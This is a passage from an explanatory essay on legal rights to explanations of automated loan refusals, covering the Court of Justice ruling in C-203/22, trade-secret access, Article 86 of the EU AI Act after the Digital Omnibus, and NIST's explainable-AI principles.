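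The Court also considered counterfactuals, though more cautiously than one might expect. It said that the Vienna court *could* find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to inform CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This permits such an explanation without requiring it. A counterfactual about income alone would also leave our applicant unaware that the lender had counted her years at her address. A letter that did what the Court describes might read:

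"We used your income (€30,000), your payment record (one missed payment) and your time at your address (two years). You would have got the loan with an income of €41,000, with no missed payment, or with seven and a half years at your address."

The Court held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly if they don't understand the reasons. It also compared translations of the law. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful" where the English has "meaningful", the Spanish and Polish words stress importance, and the English and German words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so information has to be both intelligible and useful.

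The ruling didn't specify how to check whether a person has understood an explanation. A judge who reads a loan refusal letter has usually read the case file too, so she may find the letter clearer than the applicant did. The ruling also leaves open whether the letter must suit this particular applicant or an average one. A court could ask the applicant what she would change to get the loan, but the ruling doesn't require it to.

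### Who may see the formula

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to tell CK anything more because the rest was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied people access when access would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case.

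The authority can therefore compare the letter with the formula, which the applicant can't do. But it needs a reason to look. CK could see that something was wrong, because a very good credit score is inconsistent with a refusal. The Court held that the firm had to explain how it had reached the result behind the refusal. Our applicant, by contrast, would have no obvious grounds for complaint, because "You have been in your job too briefly" is a plausible reason for a refusal.

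She also has a right to see the data the lender holds about her, so that she can check them. This would help her find a missed payment recorded by mistake. It wouldn't help with the sentence about her job, because the file also records her time in the job and so would seem to confirm the false explanation. Only someone who can see the formula, or test it on invented applicants, would find out that the letter was false. An authority that wanted to catch such letters would have to check a sample of them without waiting for complaints.

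### Article 86 and the NIST principles

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a refusal by a loan officer who had considered a program's recommendation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

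On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, makes this less clear because it postponed the duties for systems that assess creditworthiness to 2 December 2027. However, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

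But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, which are defined in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no credit system counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant refused before then would probably be wise to rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated. Even after that date, Legal 500 notes, a high-risk system already in use falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly. A lender that kept its old system might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86.

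In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. They are not law. An explainable system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes
- give explanations that are meaningful, that is, understandable to the people they are intended for
- give explanations that correctly reflect why it produced an output or how it works
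- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST recognises that a developer and a customer may need different explanations, and that a very detailed explanation can be accurate but mean little to some readers. Because NIST keeps accuracy as a separate principle, a developer cannot defend a false explanation by saying that customers understood it.

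All three texts combine the views of a good explanation, though not in the same proportions:

| | Recipient's understanding | Agreement with the facts | Success at a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice, C-203/22 | Concise and intelligible; she can understand which data the firm used | The procedure and principles "actually applied" | She can express her view and contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful" | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | She can exercise her rights (from the Act's preamble) |
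| NIST principles | Understandable to the intended audience | A separate principle of accuracy | No separate test |

US rules on loan refusals put more weight on the facts, since they accept the actual reason even if the applicant can't see its relevance. The Court of Justice also requires the true reasons, but in a form the applicant can understand and use.

These requirements can conflict when a model is too complicated for any short explanation to be accurate. A lender with such a model can't solve the problem by rewriting its letters, because any letter that applicants could understand would be misleading. The Court ruled out complexity as an excuse but did not say what a firm in this position should do. One solution would be to use a simpler model.
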